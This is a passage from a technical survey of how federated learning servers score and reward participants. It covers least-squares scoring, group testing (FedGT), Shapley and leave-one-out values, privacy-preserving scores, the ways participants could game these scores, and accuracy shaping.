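The averages above don't account for who else was in each round, although the server has this information. A participant who did well next to strong partners deserves less credit than one who did equally well next to weak ones. Basketball analysts face the same problem when they rate players by how the score changes while they are on court, and they solve it by writing one equation for every spell of play.

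Take four invented participants and five rounds, where the result is the sum of the members' qualities.

| Round | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D | 6 |
| 2 | B, C | 12 |
| 3 | C, D | 10 |
| 4 | A, B | 8 |
| 5 | A, C | 14 |

Ranked by the average result of the rounds they joined, C comes first with 12, followed by B with 10, A with 9.3 and D with 8. Solving the equations gives a different order. Rounds 1 and 5 both include A, so C must be 8 better than D. Round 3 then gives C 9 and D 1, which gives A 5 and B 3. A is better than B, and its average was lower only because one of its three rounds included D, while none of B's did.

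Without round 5, the server would have had four equations for four unknowns but no unique solution, because adding 1 to the qualities of A and C and subtracting 1 from those of B and D would leave the first four results unchanged. To determine each participant's quality, the server needs the right mixture of partners as well as enough rounds.

In general, the server collects the round results in a column v and the unknown qualities in a column u. It writes down a table A with one row per round and one column per participant, putting 1 where the participant took part and 0 elsewhere. The equations are then

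Au = v.

With more rounds than participants, the equations generally have no exact solution, because every result contains some noise. The usual answer is the least-squares solution, the set of qualities whose predictions miss the results by the smallest total squared error:

u = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv.

With fewer rounds than participants there are many exact solutions, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest sum of squares:

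u = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹v.

Pejó and colleagues give both formulas correctly, but they swap the cases in the text, saying that fewer rounds than participants leave no exact solution and that more rounds leave many. They also say that more rounds should reduce the error. This is true of the error in the estimated qualities, but their formula measures how badly the equations fit, and that misfit grows as more rounds add equations.

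Least squares removes the company effect but is more sensitive to training noise than simple averaging. With 5 of 25 participants over 100 rounds and σ_e at a tenth of σ_u, a participant one standard deviation above average would stand out at a ratio of roughly 7, compared with 2 for simple averages. If σ_e is half of σ_u, the ratios are about 1.4 and 1.3. With 100 participants, 250 rounds and the same noise, least squares does slightly worse than averaging, at about 0.7 against 0.8, because much of the data is needed to separate the effects of the 100 participants, and with only 100 rounds it is useless. Ridge regression, a common compromise, pulls the estimates towards the average and would suit a server with only a few rounds per participant.

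Improvements also shrink during training, so v is not directly observable. The ±1 rules avoid this problem by comparing neighbouring rounds, but they award C the same point whether its partner was the best participant or the worst. A server could account for both the shrinkage and the partner's quality by setting the difference between two successive improvements equal to the difference between the two groups' total qualities. This adds noise, since each equation then contains the random variation of two rounds.

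Late in training, a server could set up the same system for the updates themselves. The changes in membership that let it score individual participants therefore also weaken the protection they get from secure aggregation.

### When the noise does not fall evenly

Pejó and colleagues acknowledge that selection adds noise but argue that the effect should be similar for everyone because the server picks participants uniformly at random. That is true on average, but in any one run some participants are luckier than others, as the spread in selection frequency shows, and a real project is usually run only once. Many systems also don't select participants uniformly.

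Phones are not equally available, as seen in Google's keyboard training. Those that charge at the same hours tend to join the same rounds, which makes both the averages and the equations less reliable. If two participants always appear together, their columns in A are identical, and further rounds cannot separate their scores. A server may also favor some participants, such as those with fast connections, or drop slow ones once enough others have reported.

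The bias grows when the server uses scores to select participants. *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a server that alternates between picking participants at random and picking those with the highest estimated contributions, to reach good accuracy sooner. This may well be sensible for training, but a participant whose early scores are low by chance gets few opportunities to raise them. If a server picked 10 of 100 participants at random in one round out of ten and took the top ten in the others, someone who stayed outside the top ten would join about one round in 100, compared with ten in 100 if every selection were random.

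If the server chose participants by their undivided totals from the three rules, it would favor those it had the least data on. Most totals fall as participants join more rounds, so one that had never been picked would rank near the top with a score of zero. The server would keep choosing such participants until they too had lost enough points to rank lower.

Differences in the kind of data are the hardest case, because a participant then no longer has a single quality u_n. If two hospitals both treat a rare disease, each adds a lot when the other is absent and little when the other is present, and the linear system has no term for this. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) measured how much participants' scores varied from round to round. When everyone had similar data, the scores varied so little that scoring a single round might be enough. They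 varied clearly more on a set of colour images when data differed and participants were few. The number of participants may matter partly because of arithmetic, since each of 20 participants will tend to get a smaller score than each of four, and smaller scores vary less.

Contribution scores can also change considerably with the method the server uses to combine updates. *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) addresses this by generating additional samples of each participant's contribution, which made the scores more consistent. The additional samples cannot make up for a participant having joined too few rounds.

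### Balanced schedules and designed groups

The simplest remedy is to have every participant join equally often. A server can shuffle its 100 participants, work through the list ten at a time, and shuffle again. After 100 rounds, everyone has joined exactly ten, one in each block of ten rounds. In the illustration with the Ugly, this removes the spread from frequency and cuts the spread from timing from about 0.4 points to 0.04. Each update is still hidden among ten. The schedule needs participants who are available when selected, so it suits organisations better than phones, and it doesn't remove the company effect.

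In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) go further and also choose which participants are grouped together. They borrow from group testing, a way to find a few infected people by testing pooled samples. Within one round, the server sorts the participants into overlapping groups and runs secure aggregation separately in each, which gives it one combined model per group. All the groups start from the same shared model, so differences in how often or when participants are selected have no effect.

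Their smallest example has five participants and two groups, one containing 1, 2 and 4 and the other 2, 3 and 5. If only the first group produces a bad model, the culprit is 1 or 4, because participant 2 is also in the second group. If both groups produce bad models, the simplest explanation is that participant 2 is the culprit. Some group tests will be wrong, so in larger cases the server uses the mathematics of error-correcting codes, which recover a message when some of its digits arrive wrong. To run the tests, the server measures each group model on 100 held-out examples, clusters the models, and treats the cluster with the best results as clean.

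The main experiments placed 15 participants in eight overlapping groups of four. Ordinary secure aggregation would hide each update among all 15, but here the server could combine the group results to narrow that to four, though no further. The test round also took about twice the communication of a normal one. The design could handle up to five attackers, the largest number for which the chance of an attacker in every group stayed within 20%. If every group tests bad, the method flags everyone.

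Attackers in one experiment labelled horses as deer, and in another they labelled melanomas as moles. The server ran the test once, in the fifth round. One version of FedGT flags every participant above a threshold of suspicion, and the other first estimates the number of attackers and flags only that many.

| Five attackers among 15 | No defence | FedGT, threshold | FedGT, estimated number | Attackers known and removed |
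|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses classed as deer | 38.4% | 5.3% | 18.6% | 3.7% |
| Overall accuracy, object images | 78.1% | 76.5% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Melanomas classed as moles | 38.7% | 17.7% | 22.7% | 20.0% |
| Balanced accuracy, skin images | 60.3% | 54.9% | 61.4% | 61.0% |

The threshold version stopped most of the damage to the model's recognition of horses and melanomas, but in both cases the model was less accurate overall than with no defence, because the server also excluded honest participants. On the skin images it excluded them even when nobody attacked, and accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.7% in a single run. The participants there had very different images, and two had data so unusual that it alone could make a group look contaminated. Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues point out that removing such participants sometimes helps the model, which is how the threshold version did better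 on melanomas than a server that knew exactly who the attackers were. Excluding them is still a serious fault in a reward rule, because a clinic with unusual patients would lose its pay for having data that others lack.

The attackers in these experiments corrupted their data. A free-rider in a group of four weakens the group's step by about a quarter without corrupting anything, and a test designed to detect contaminated models may miss so small a change.

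In *Detect & Score*, Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo combine designed groups with the three rules and report how much it helps to repeat the test. With eight groups, a single round gives 56 comparisons, counting each pair in both directions, while the original rules make only 38 in a 20-round run. Yet testing in one round gave F1 scores between 0.50 and 0.79, and testing in every round but the first raised them to between 0.72 and 1.00. The single-round scores are the best from any round, so the true gain is probably larger. Repeating the test with the same groups brought no improvement, as one would expect if the same partners keep sharing the same results.

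Ranking participants takes more information than sorting them into honest and dishonest, and FedGT's own suspicion levels made poor contribution scores. Their correlation with true label quality was 0.76 when data were similar and 0.43 and 0.30 when they differed, well below the combined method's in every case.

Designed groups are hard to use with large populations in which only some participants join each round. The server could spread the groups over successive rounds, but it would then have to choose participants by the design instead of at random, which may bias the model, and compare results from different stages of training. Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo tried this, rescaling the improvements to a common expected size, but got no meaningful results. They suggest, but did not test, a compromise in which everyone joins one early round for a group test, the server discards the suspects,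 and training continues with ordinary selection and scores based on neighbouring rounds. If the participants cannot talk to one another, an attacker would not know which round was the test.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues conclude that neither FedGT nor the original rules directly suit organisations that all join every round and want each contribution hidden among as many others as possible. FedGT hides each contribution among fewer others, and the original rules depend on selecting a subset of participants each round. Their own alternative requires full participation, and they leave sampling of participants by the server to future work.

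### Scores for participants who were not selected

*Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2021) examines a scheme that computes a Shapley value, a participant's average marginal contribution over all possible groups, in each round and adds up the results. Participants who aren't selected get zero for that round, so two participants with identical data can end up with quite different scores. If 10 of 100 participants are selected at random in each of 100 rounds, the number of rounds that two of them join will differ by about 3.4 on average, a third of the typical total of 10. Some methods address this by giving participants credit for rounds they missed.

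Fan and colleagues treat the missing values as gaps in a table. Each row is a round, each column is a possible group of participants, and each entry records how much that group would have improved the model in that round. In each row, the server can fill in only the entries for groups made up of selected participants. Successive rounds start from similar models, so the rows resemble one another, and Fan and colleagues prove that under mild conditions a few underlying patterns approximately describe the whole table. An algorithm can then estimate the gaps, much as a film service predicts what a viewer would think of films they have not seen. If the estimates are good, participants with the same data get nearly the same score and those who add nothing get nearly zero. With 100 participants the table would have about 10³⁰ columns, so the server works with a random sample of them.

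In *Contribution Evaluation of Heterogeneous Participants in Federated Learning via Prototypical Representations*, Guo, Yao and colleagues (2024) use a much smaller table with one column per participant. They score each selected participant by how its model represents each class of data, which requires no test set, and then fill in the missing rounds in a similar way. They present this as the first treatment of unselected participants, though Fan and colleagues had addressed the same unfairness three years earlier. Their experiments selected 10 of 50 participants in each of 1,000 rounds, so each participant joined about 200 rounds, with a standard deviation of 13. Because the experiments were so long, frequency varied by only 6%, compared with 30% in the 100-participant setting above, which made them an easy test of a method for filling gaps.

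Both methods require each selected participant's own model, so neither works with secure aggregation. A server that has only group results can still fill in missed rounds more crudely, by dividing each participant's total score by the number of rounds it joined. This assumes that the participant would have scored its own average in every round it missed. The assumption is more reasonable if each round is measured against others at the same stage before averaging, because a participant who joined mostly late rounds is then not credited with late-round results for the early ones.

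## Scoring each participant's own effect

A server that can read individual updates can judge a participant separately from its partners. It leaves that participant's update out of the average, tests the model again and measures how much worse the model performs.

Write v(S) for the quality of the model that a group S of participants produces, measured as the gain in test accuracy over the model they started from. A group with nobody in it has v = 0. The marginal contribution of participant n to a group S is the difference n makes by joining:

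v(S with n) − v(S).

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out takes just one marginal contribution, the one to the group of all the other participants:

LOO(n) = v(everyone) − v(everyone except n).

In an invented example, three hospitals train a model together. A and B hold the same data, and C holds different data. The model's performance is 0.6 with A, B, or both, 0.3 with C alone, and 0.8 with C and at least one of the others. Removing C lowers performance from 0.8 to 0.6, so C scores 0.2. Removing either A or B alone leaves it at 0.8 because the other has the same data, so A and B each score 0.

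The scores add up to 0.2, although the group achieved 0.8. Either A or B could leave without harming the model, but if both left, it would fall to 0.3.

In a large group almost everyone is in A's position, because the others' data cover most of what is in any one participant's data. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation for Horizontal Federated Learning*, tested leave-one-out on a spam filter for text messages trained by 50 participants. Removing the participants it ranked highest had about the same effect on the filter as removing those it ranked lowest. The time needed to retrain without each participant also grew almost in proportion to their number, from 250 seconds for 100 participants to 1,136 seconds for 500.

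### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a fuller answer in 1953. If the participants joined one at a time, each could be credited with the improvement when it joined. Shapley's method averages that credit over every possible order of joining.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
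| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.233 |

As a formula, with N participants,

φ_n = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S with n) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain n, and |S| is the number of members of S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before n.

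Shapley proved that this is the only score with four properties, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(everyone). Once scores become money, this is budget balance.
- Symmetry: two participants who would add the same to every group get the same score.
- Null player: a participant who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Linearity: if the server adds two measures of quality together, each participant's score is the sum of its scores on the two.

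### Data that others also hold

Shapley and leave-one-out scores treat duplicate data differently. Suppose A and C start without B, with Shapley scores of 0.55 and 0.25. B then joins with a copy of A's data, which doesn't change the model. B gets a Shapley score of 0.283, which comes from a drop of 0.267 in A's score and 0.017 in C's. Under leave-one-out, B would get zero, but A's score would also fall from 0.5 to zero.

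Leave-one-out therefore gives a hospital a strong reason to look for data that nobody else has, but no reason to join if another hospital already has the same data. Shapley also pays for common data, splitting the payment for each kind among the hospitals that hold it. This keeps A and B in the group but risks attracting hospitals with a third and fourth copy of their data.

A participant can also raise its score by joining under several names. If A and B are one organisation, it collects 0.567 instead of 0.55, and with more names its total approaches 0.6. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that Shapley has this weakness in games with diminishing returns, where a participant adds less to a larger group. The Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every possible group instead of every order, removes the gain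 in this case. It gives A and B 0.275 each, together the 0.55 that A would get alone. However, it gives C 0.225, so the scores add up to 0.775 and somebody has to decide what happens to the rest.

The example is extreme because A and B hold identical data. Two hospitals with similar patients give the model more examples than one would, so the second usually improves it. A phone user can also pose as several participants much more easily than a hospital that has signed a contract.

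### Shapley scores round by round

Calculating each participant's effect exactly requires a separately trained model for every possible group of participants. There are 512 groups for nine participants and more than a million for 20. *Rewarding the Heroes* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) treats exact calculation as infeasible at about 20 participants.

The usual shortcut avoids retraining. The server keeps every update, and to find out what A and C would have produced in a round, it averages only their two updates and tests the result. *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (2020) does this among the participants selected in each round and adds up the scores over all rounds. As *A Survey on Data Pricing* (2020) explains, one round's scores always add up to the change in quality in that round:

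Σ φ_n(i) = ω_i,

where φ_n(i) is participant n's score in round i and the sum runs over the members of S_i. Over the whole training the scores add up to the total gain in accuracy. The totals under the three ±1 rules depend only on how many rounds went badly. Unselected participants still get zero, the unfairness that Fan and colleagues tried to repair.

This version, multi-round Shapley, seems to lose little accuracy. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared it with Shapley values from full retraining for nine participants on four image datasets and found rank correlations between 0.97 and 1.00.

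The server still has to test a model for every group in every round. With ten participants, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *GTG-Shapley* that these tests took 98.5% of the computing time. They reduced the number of tests in three ways. If a round hardly changed the model, everyone gets zero for that round. Within each order of joining, the server stops testing once the partial group does nearly as well as the full one, and the remaining participants get zero for that order. Because the first to join always appear to contribute most, the server also rotates everyone through the first few places instead of choosing them at random.

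On handwritten digits, the method was 7.4 times as fast as the next fastest when all participants had similar data. Its scores were at least as close to the exact ones as its rivals' scores, both in that setting and in four others with differing or noisy data. But the method skips rounds that add little, as late rounds do, so a participant selected only late in training could earn nothing for honest work.

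Cheng and colleagues sort participants into groups whose updates point in similar directions, about ten groups for 100 participants. They estimate a Shapley value for each group and then divide it among the members. On chest X-rays, this took under 15 seconds, compared with over five hours for a standard sampling method. The resulting scores had rank correlations above 0.93 with the exact Shapley values.

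Grouping can also remove the gain from submitting a copy. If the server put A and B in one group, that group would get 0.55 and C would get 0.25. The way the method divides each group's score is harder to defend as fair. It favours updates that point towards better test results so strongly that, at the paper's settings, one member can receive 148 times as much as another. The aim is to avoid penalising hospitals with rare cases, whose updates look like outliers. Shapley values would rarely differ this much between participants with similar updates.

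### What secure aggregation leaves

All these methods require the server to average some updates without the others, which secure aggregation prevents. The server has only the model before the round, M_0, and the model after it, M. In the example, it can compute v(nobody) = 0 and v(everyone) = 0.8, but not v for any other group.

One way round this is to put participants in groups and apply secure aggregation within each, as FedGT does to find attackers. Ma, Cao and Xiong (2021), in *Transparent Contribution Evaluation for Secure Federated Learning on Blockchain*, shuffle the participants into new groups each round, calculate a Shapley value for each group and divide it equally among the members. Scoring nine participants took 2 seconds with two groups and 77 seconds with nine, compared with 316 seconds for Shapley with retraining. More groups give finer scores but less privacy, and there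 is none when each participant is in a separate group.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues instead hide every update among all participants and ask the participants to help. Participant n knows its own update U_n. It can therefore test two models that the server cannot build, M_0 + U_n, with only its own update added, and M − U_n, with only its own update removed. Their Fair-Private score averages n's marginal contribution to nobody and its marginal contribution to everyone else:

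α(n) = ½ { [v(M) − v(M − U_n)] + [v(M_0 + U_n) − v(M_0)] }.

It then scales the results so that they add up to v(M):

FP(n) = v(M) × α(n) / Σ α(j).

In the example, α is (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3 for A and for B and (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25 for C. These add up to 0.85, so A and B each get 0.8 × 0.3/0.85 = 0.282 and C gets 0.235, almost exactly the Shapley values. The score satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom. It does not satisfy linearity, which the paper describes as mainly a technical condition and shows that no efficient score can satisfy under secure aggregation.

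Because the scaling uses v(M), a server that pays participants has to measure the change in quality since the start of the round, as the example does. Otherwise it would pay for the model's entire accuracy again in every round.

A can inflate its score because it reports its own results. If A falsely claimed that its update alone produced the whole 0.8 and that the others achieved nothing without it, its score would rise from 0.282 to 0.474.

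### Letting the others decide

The Everybody-Else score takes the measurements for participant n from the other participants only. Each other participant j reports how far the full model beats j's own update alone, and how much the model without j improves on M_0. Both results include n's work:

β(n) = Σ [v(M) − v(M_0 + U_j)] / (N − 1)²

γ(n) = Σ [v(M − U_j) − v(M_0)] / (N − 1)²,

where the sums run over all participants j except n. The score is the average of β(n) and γ(n), again scaled so that the scores add up to v(M). In the example A and B get 0.271 each and C gets 0.258.

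These scores are closer together than the Shapley values, and a little algebra shows why. Before scaling, with honest reports, the Everybody-Else score equals

[ (N − 1)(v(M) − v(M_0)) − Σ α(j) + α(n) ] / (N − 1)²,

where Σ α(j) includes everyone. The only part that differs between participants is α(n), the Fair-Private score before scaling. Everybody-Else therefore puts participants in the same order as Fair-Private, but adds the same large amount to everyone's score.

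That amount also goes to free-riders. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give an example with three participants whose contributions of 0, 1 and 2 simply add up to 3. The first adds nothing to any group but gets 0.75, while the others get 1 and 1.25.

The problem gets worse in larger groups. If nine participants each contribute 1 point and their contributions add up, everyone scores 1. If one of them skips the training, the total falls to 8, and both Shapley and Fair-Private give the shirker nothing. Everybody-Else gives the shirker 0.875 and the others 0.891. Dividing the 8 points equally would give everyone 0.889, so Everybody-Else deters shirking barely better than equal shares would.

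The paper treats the loss of the null-player axiom as a minor drawback because real free-riders can send noise instead of an easily detected zero. That doesn't seem to address the problem, since a free-rider who sends harmless noise also adds almost nothing, and Everybody-Else would still give it almost a full share. The paper also assumes that everyone trains honestly because they want a good model. If participants might skip the training, a reward rule has to give them a reason to do it.

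The score is also not fully protected from lies. A participant's reports don't enter its own β and γ, but the scores must add up to a fixed total, so lowering the others' scores raises its own. In the example, A could raise its score from 0.271 to 0.4 by making the same false claim as before. With nine equal participants, lying this way would raise a participant's score from 1 to 1.125 under Everybody-Else, and from 1 to about 4.8 under Fair-Private. Everybody-Else is therefore much harder to cheat, especially in larger groups. In the paper's brain-scan experiment, which had six participants, one participant's reports still made up between 13% and 31% of a rival's score. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest using the median of the reports instead of the sum.

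### How well the private scores match Shapley

The experiments used CIFAR10 and three sets of medical images, with nine participants holding different mixtures of data. The table shows the rank correlations of tenth-round scores, averaged over ten runs, with multi-round Shapley and with Shapley values from full retraining.

| Dataset | Leave-one-out, multi-round | Fair-Private, multi-round | Everybody-Else, multi-round | Leave-one-out, retrained | Fair-Private, retrained | Everybody-Else, retrained |
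|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Brain scans | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tissue slides | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The two new scores clearly beat leave-one-out, even though each participant needs to test only one extra model. With 15 participants, leave-one-out's correlation with multi-round Shapley fell to between 0.43 and 0.68, while Fair-Private's stayed between 0.84 and 0.87. Both new scores did worse in earlier rounds and when participants' data was more alike, because the participants are then harder to tell apart.

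The formulas imply identical rankings for the two new scores, so the small differences between their columns probably come from separate runs or code details. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the flattening in Everybody-Else, which matters a great deal for pay. The paper compares the sizes of the scores only after subtracting the lowest score, which removes much of the flattening. A server could also subtract the lowest score before paying, but then the participant who ranked last would get nothing, even if they had worked well.

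Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also let one of nine participants mislabel its data. Both new scores ranked it last more often than leave-one-out did, and almost as often as multi-round Shapley. The researchers did not test a free-rider, the case where their two scores differ most.

### Scores that depend on the server's choices

A contribution score measures a participant's effect on a particular model, so it can change when the server builds or tests the model differently. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (Geimer, Fiz and State, 2024) found that rewards based on Shapley scores varied considerably with how the server combined the updates. In *FedRandom*, Geimer and colleagues point out that no single method is clearly right, so the participant who earns least can always object to the server's choice.

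The proposed remedy is to train many times, pick the averaging method at random in every round, and average the scores. Across 324 set-ups with 30 extra runs each, this came closer to a benchmark in 85% of cases than averaging the scores from eight fixed methods. However, the benchmark was the size of each participant's dataset, which a server could ask for and which does not measure the quality of the data.

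Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, ran a broader test with five participants on CIFAR10, running each setting ten times. They scored participants with GTG-Shapley and with a second method, here called the similarity score, which rewards a participant whose update points the same way as the combined one. They compared plain averaging with four other ways of combining updates, two designed for participants with differing data and two designed to resist attackers. Krum, one of the attack-resistant methods, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

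In the most revealing setting the participants had similar images, but a growing share of their labels was random.

| Share of random labels | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score, plain averaging | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| Similarity score, Krum | 0.188 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| GTG-Shapley, plain averaging | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.189 |
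| GTG-Shapley, Krum | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.203 |

With plain averaging, the similarity score ranked all five participants correctly. With Krum, it scored a participant whose labels were all random higher than the one with perfect labels. GTG-Shapley did not rank the participants correctly under either method. Its scores varied between runs by about 0.03 to 0.06, more than most of the differences between participants.

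The averaging methods for differing data had much less effect. When one participant held 51% of the data and another only 6%, the average similarity scores under the three methods agreed to within 0.001. Pejo and colleagues report a typical difference of 0.17 in this setting, which does not fit the averages they print. GTG-Shapley gave the largest data holder 0.187, 0.215 or 0.207, depending on the averaging method, but scores from repeated runs with the same averaging method varied just as widely. A participant's low pay could therefore result from chance as easily as from the averaging method.

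A participant's score also depends on the test data. Xie, Su and Mi (2026), in *Beyond Non-IID*, study a server that trains a model for its own users, whose data may differ greatly from the participants'. They use leave-one-out on a small dataset held by the server to choose whom to train with, and find that a participant's usefulness varies considerably from round to round. If the server only needs two of ten kinds of image, a participant with excellent examples of the other eight is of little use to it. Scoring participants this way may be reasonable for a company that buys updates, but a group of hospitals with different patients would have to agree on the test set before anyone could call the scores fair.

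### Gaming an individual score

Individual scores also create new ways to cheat. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) examines Shapley values that require retraining. The server asks the members of a group to train again to find out what that group would have achieved, but nothing forces them to use the same data as before. A participant can do better or worse work in these extra runs, whichever raises its score.

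With three participants who each held several blocks of data, this raised the cheat's Shapley value by 106% to 210% in three kinds of federated learning. Leave-one-out scores rose by as much as 53,265%, from a starting value close to zero. That is a factor of about 530, or nearly three orders of magnitude, though the paper's introduction describes it as four.

Zheng and colleagues then work out which scores remove the temptation to cheat, which comes from runs that use only part of a participant's data. Their alternative, Truth-Shapley, first scores each participant as a whole, using either all of its data or none, and then divides that score among its blocks. A participant's score can then rise only if the runs it joins go well. If it believes that its real data gives the best model, honesty is its best choice, and in the experiments the attack gained nothing. Truth-Shapley is a rare incentive-compatible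 contribution score, but it doesn't help a server that rebuilds models from updates, because a participant can still tamper with the update itself.

Pejo and colleagues studied that kind of tampering, again with five participants. They assumed the cheater knows how the server calculates scores and sees everyone else's updates before sending its own. Secure aggregation would prevent the cheater from seeing those updates, but it would also hide them from the server, which needs them to calculate the scores.

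A cheat could build an update to raise its own score. On census data, this raised its GTG-Shapley score in a single round by between 54% and 160%, depending on the round and on how similar the participants' data was. Leave-one-out scores roughly tripled in most cases, though from very low starting points. The method needed the server's whole test set. The update also lowered the model's error on that test set, so Pejo and colleagues wonder whether this counts as an attack and say that the cheat deserves its higher score. That seems too generous, because an update fitted to the test set will do well on it without necessarily helping on new data, and the server has no other test to reveal the difference.

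A cheat could also try to lower a chosen rival's score while keeping the model's error in that round almost unchanged. The attack needed only 1% to 3% of the test data. On clothing images, when participants held similar data, the rival's GTG-Shapley score fell by 17% to 31% in a single round. On census data it fell by about 1% or less, and when participants held similar data, most of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The cheat's own score always fell by more than the rival's, so the attack only makes sense for a participant that cares more about hurting a competitor than about its own reward. Repeating it over many rounds also damaged the model so visibly that simple monitoring would catch it.

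Exaggerated updates are easier to catch than some other cheats. *Reward Fraud Attack and Defense for Federated Learning Based on Gradient Scale-up* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that participants can increase their rewards by exaggerating the size of their updates, and that checking the size of each update exposes them. As with most such checks, the server has to see the individual updates.

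### Individual or group scores

Individual scores reward each participant for its own work. In the earlier example with ten participants, each adds 0.1 to an expected improvement of 1 and pays £1 to train. A group bonus had to be so large that the server paid out £331 a round on average. If the server can measure each contribution and the contributions add up to the total improvement, paying £10 per unit of improvement gives each participant the £1 it needs to cover training, for a total of £10. Luck also matters less, because the models with and without a participant come from the same round and share most of that round's training noise.

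Shapley scores also avoid Holmström's obstacle, which arises because a team's output does not reveal who slacked off. With diminishing returns, a participant's Shapley value is at least as large as its leave-one-out score, and the value is zero if the participant's update adds nothing to any group. Anyone whose training is worth more to the group than it costs will therefore train, and the payments still add up to exactly the amount available. But the payments lead to too much training, since A and B would both train on the same data when one of them would be enough.

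These advantages depend on the server reading every update, or at least the sums of small groups. Hospitals that chose federated learning because they could not share patient data may find this unacceptable. Fair-Private avoids the problem but relies on participants to report their own results honestly. Group scores are coarse, but they don't require participants to report results, and a participant can change them only by changing the model.

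For a handful of organisations bound by contract, I would choose Fair-Private with occasional audits, in which a trusted third party recomputes a few participants' reports. Privacy would no longer be complete, because participants could not be anonymous in an audit and someone would have to hold the updates long enough to check them. For thousands of phones, individual scores make little sense under either approach, because each phone's effect on a round is too small to measure.

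## What can be paid, withheld or taken away

A score changes what participants do only if something they care about depends on it. The server can pay them, give them a better or worse model, keep their deposit, or shut them out of later rounds. Nearly all proposed schemes assume that the server can tell what each participant contributed, which secure aggregation prevents.

### A worse model for those who contribute less

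The server does not need money to motivate participants if it controls something they already want. Karimireddy and colleagues used a theoretical model to predict that a single participant would gather all the data, and they propose a remedy called accuracy shaping. It works because a server can always hand out a model that is worse than its best one, for example by training on part of the data or adding noise to the parameters.

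Participants send their data points to the server, which knows what a point costs each of them and announces the rule in advance. Suppose participant i has a cost of c_i per point, would gather m_i* points if it worked alone, and sends m_i points. The accuracy of the model it gets back depends on m_i:

- Up to m_i* points, it gets a(m_i), the accuracy of a model trained only on its own data.
- From m_i* to a limit m_i^max, it gets a(m_i*) + (c_i + ε)(m_i − m_i*), where ε is a tiny positive number.
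- From m_i^max upwards, it gets the model trained on everyone's data.

The limit is where the second formula reaches the accuracy of the full model. Below m_i*, a participant is as well off as if it worked alone, so it earns nothing if it sends nothing. Above m_i*, each further data point costs c_i and earns the participant slightly more than c_i in accuracy, so it keeps contributing until the server has no better model to offer.

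In the earlier free-riding example, ten participants each gather 100 points and reach an accuracy of 0.75 when they work alone. Under accuracy shaping, each sends about 261 points, and the total of about 2,608 gives an accuracy of 0.911. The server pays nobody, and it never has to withhold the full model because everyone sends enough to get it.

The participants gain nothing from this, though they gather more than five times the 464 points that would be best for the group. Each ends up with 0.911 − 0.261 = 0.65, exactly what it had alone, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this holds in general. With ordinary sharing, free-riding included, the same ten had 0.74 on average and none had less than 0.65. The extra accuracy benefits the people who use the model, such as passengers in self-driving cars. A government may want that, but ten hospitals writing their own rules would have little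 reason to choose this scheme.

The rule is more useful for tasks that nobody would start alone. At a cost of 0.04 per point, it leads ten participants to send about 20 points each and reach an accuracy of 0.81, although each only breaks even. Everyone sending nothing is also an equilibrium, since the server then has no data with which to reward anyone. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the platform could prevent this by committing to supply some data itself.

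Participants can gain by overstating their costs. If one of the ten claims a cost of 0.002 instead of 0.001, the server expects it to gather only 63 points alone and offers it twice as much accuracy for each further point. That participant then gets the full model for 169 points, and its utility rises from 0.65 to 0.74. Karimireddy and colleagues have a version for costs that the server cannot verify, in which the server has to give something up to get honest answers.

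A more basic obstacle is that the server receives the data itself, which federated learning is meant to avoid. *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) extends accuracy shaping to participants who keep their data and whose data differs. The server also keeps a fixed share of the value it gets from the model and pays the rest to participants for the data points they use beyond what they would have used alone. However, the server relies on participants to report how many points they used, so one that overstates the number could get both a better model and more money.

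They also drop the assumption that equal gains in accuracy are worth the same. One of their examples values an accuracy of a at 1/(1 − a)² − 1, so going from 48% to 49% is worth about 0.15 and going from 98% to 99% is worth 7,500. They report that their mechanism raises utility by more than three orders of magnitude over the baselines and data contribution by more than four. With such a steep value function, a slightly better model can produce an enormous gain in utility, so the utility figure is a poor measure of how much the models improved.

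### Models as pay during training

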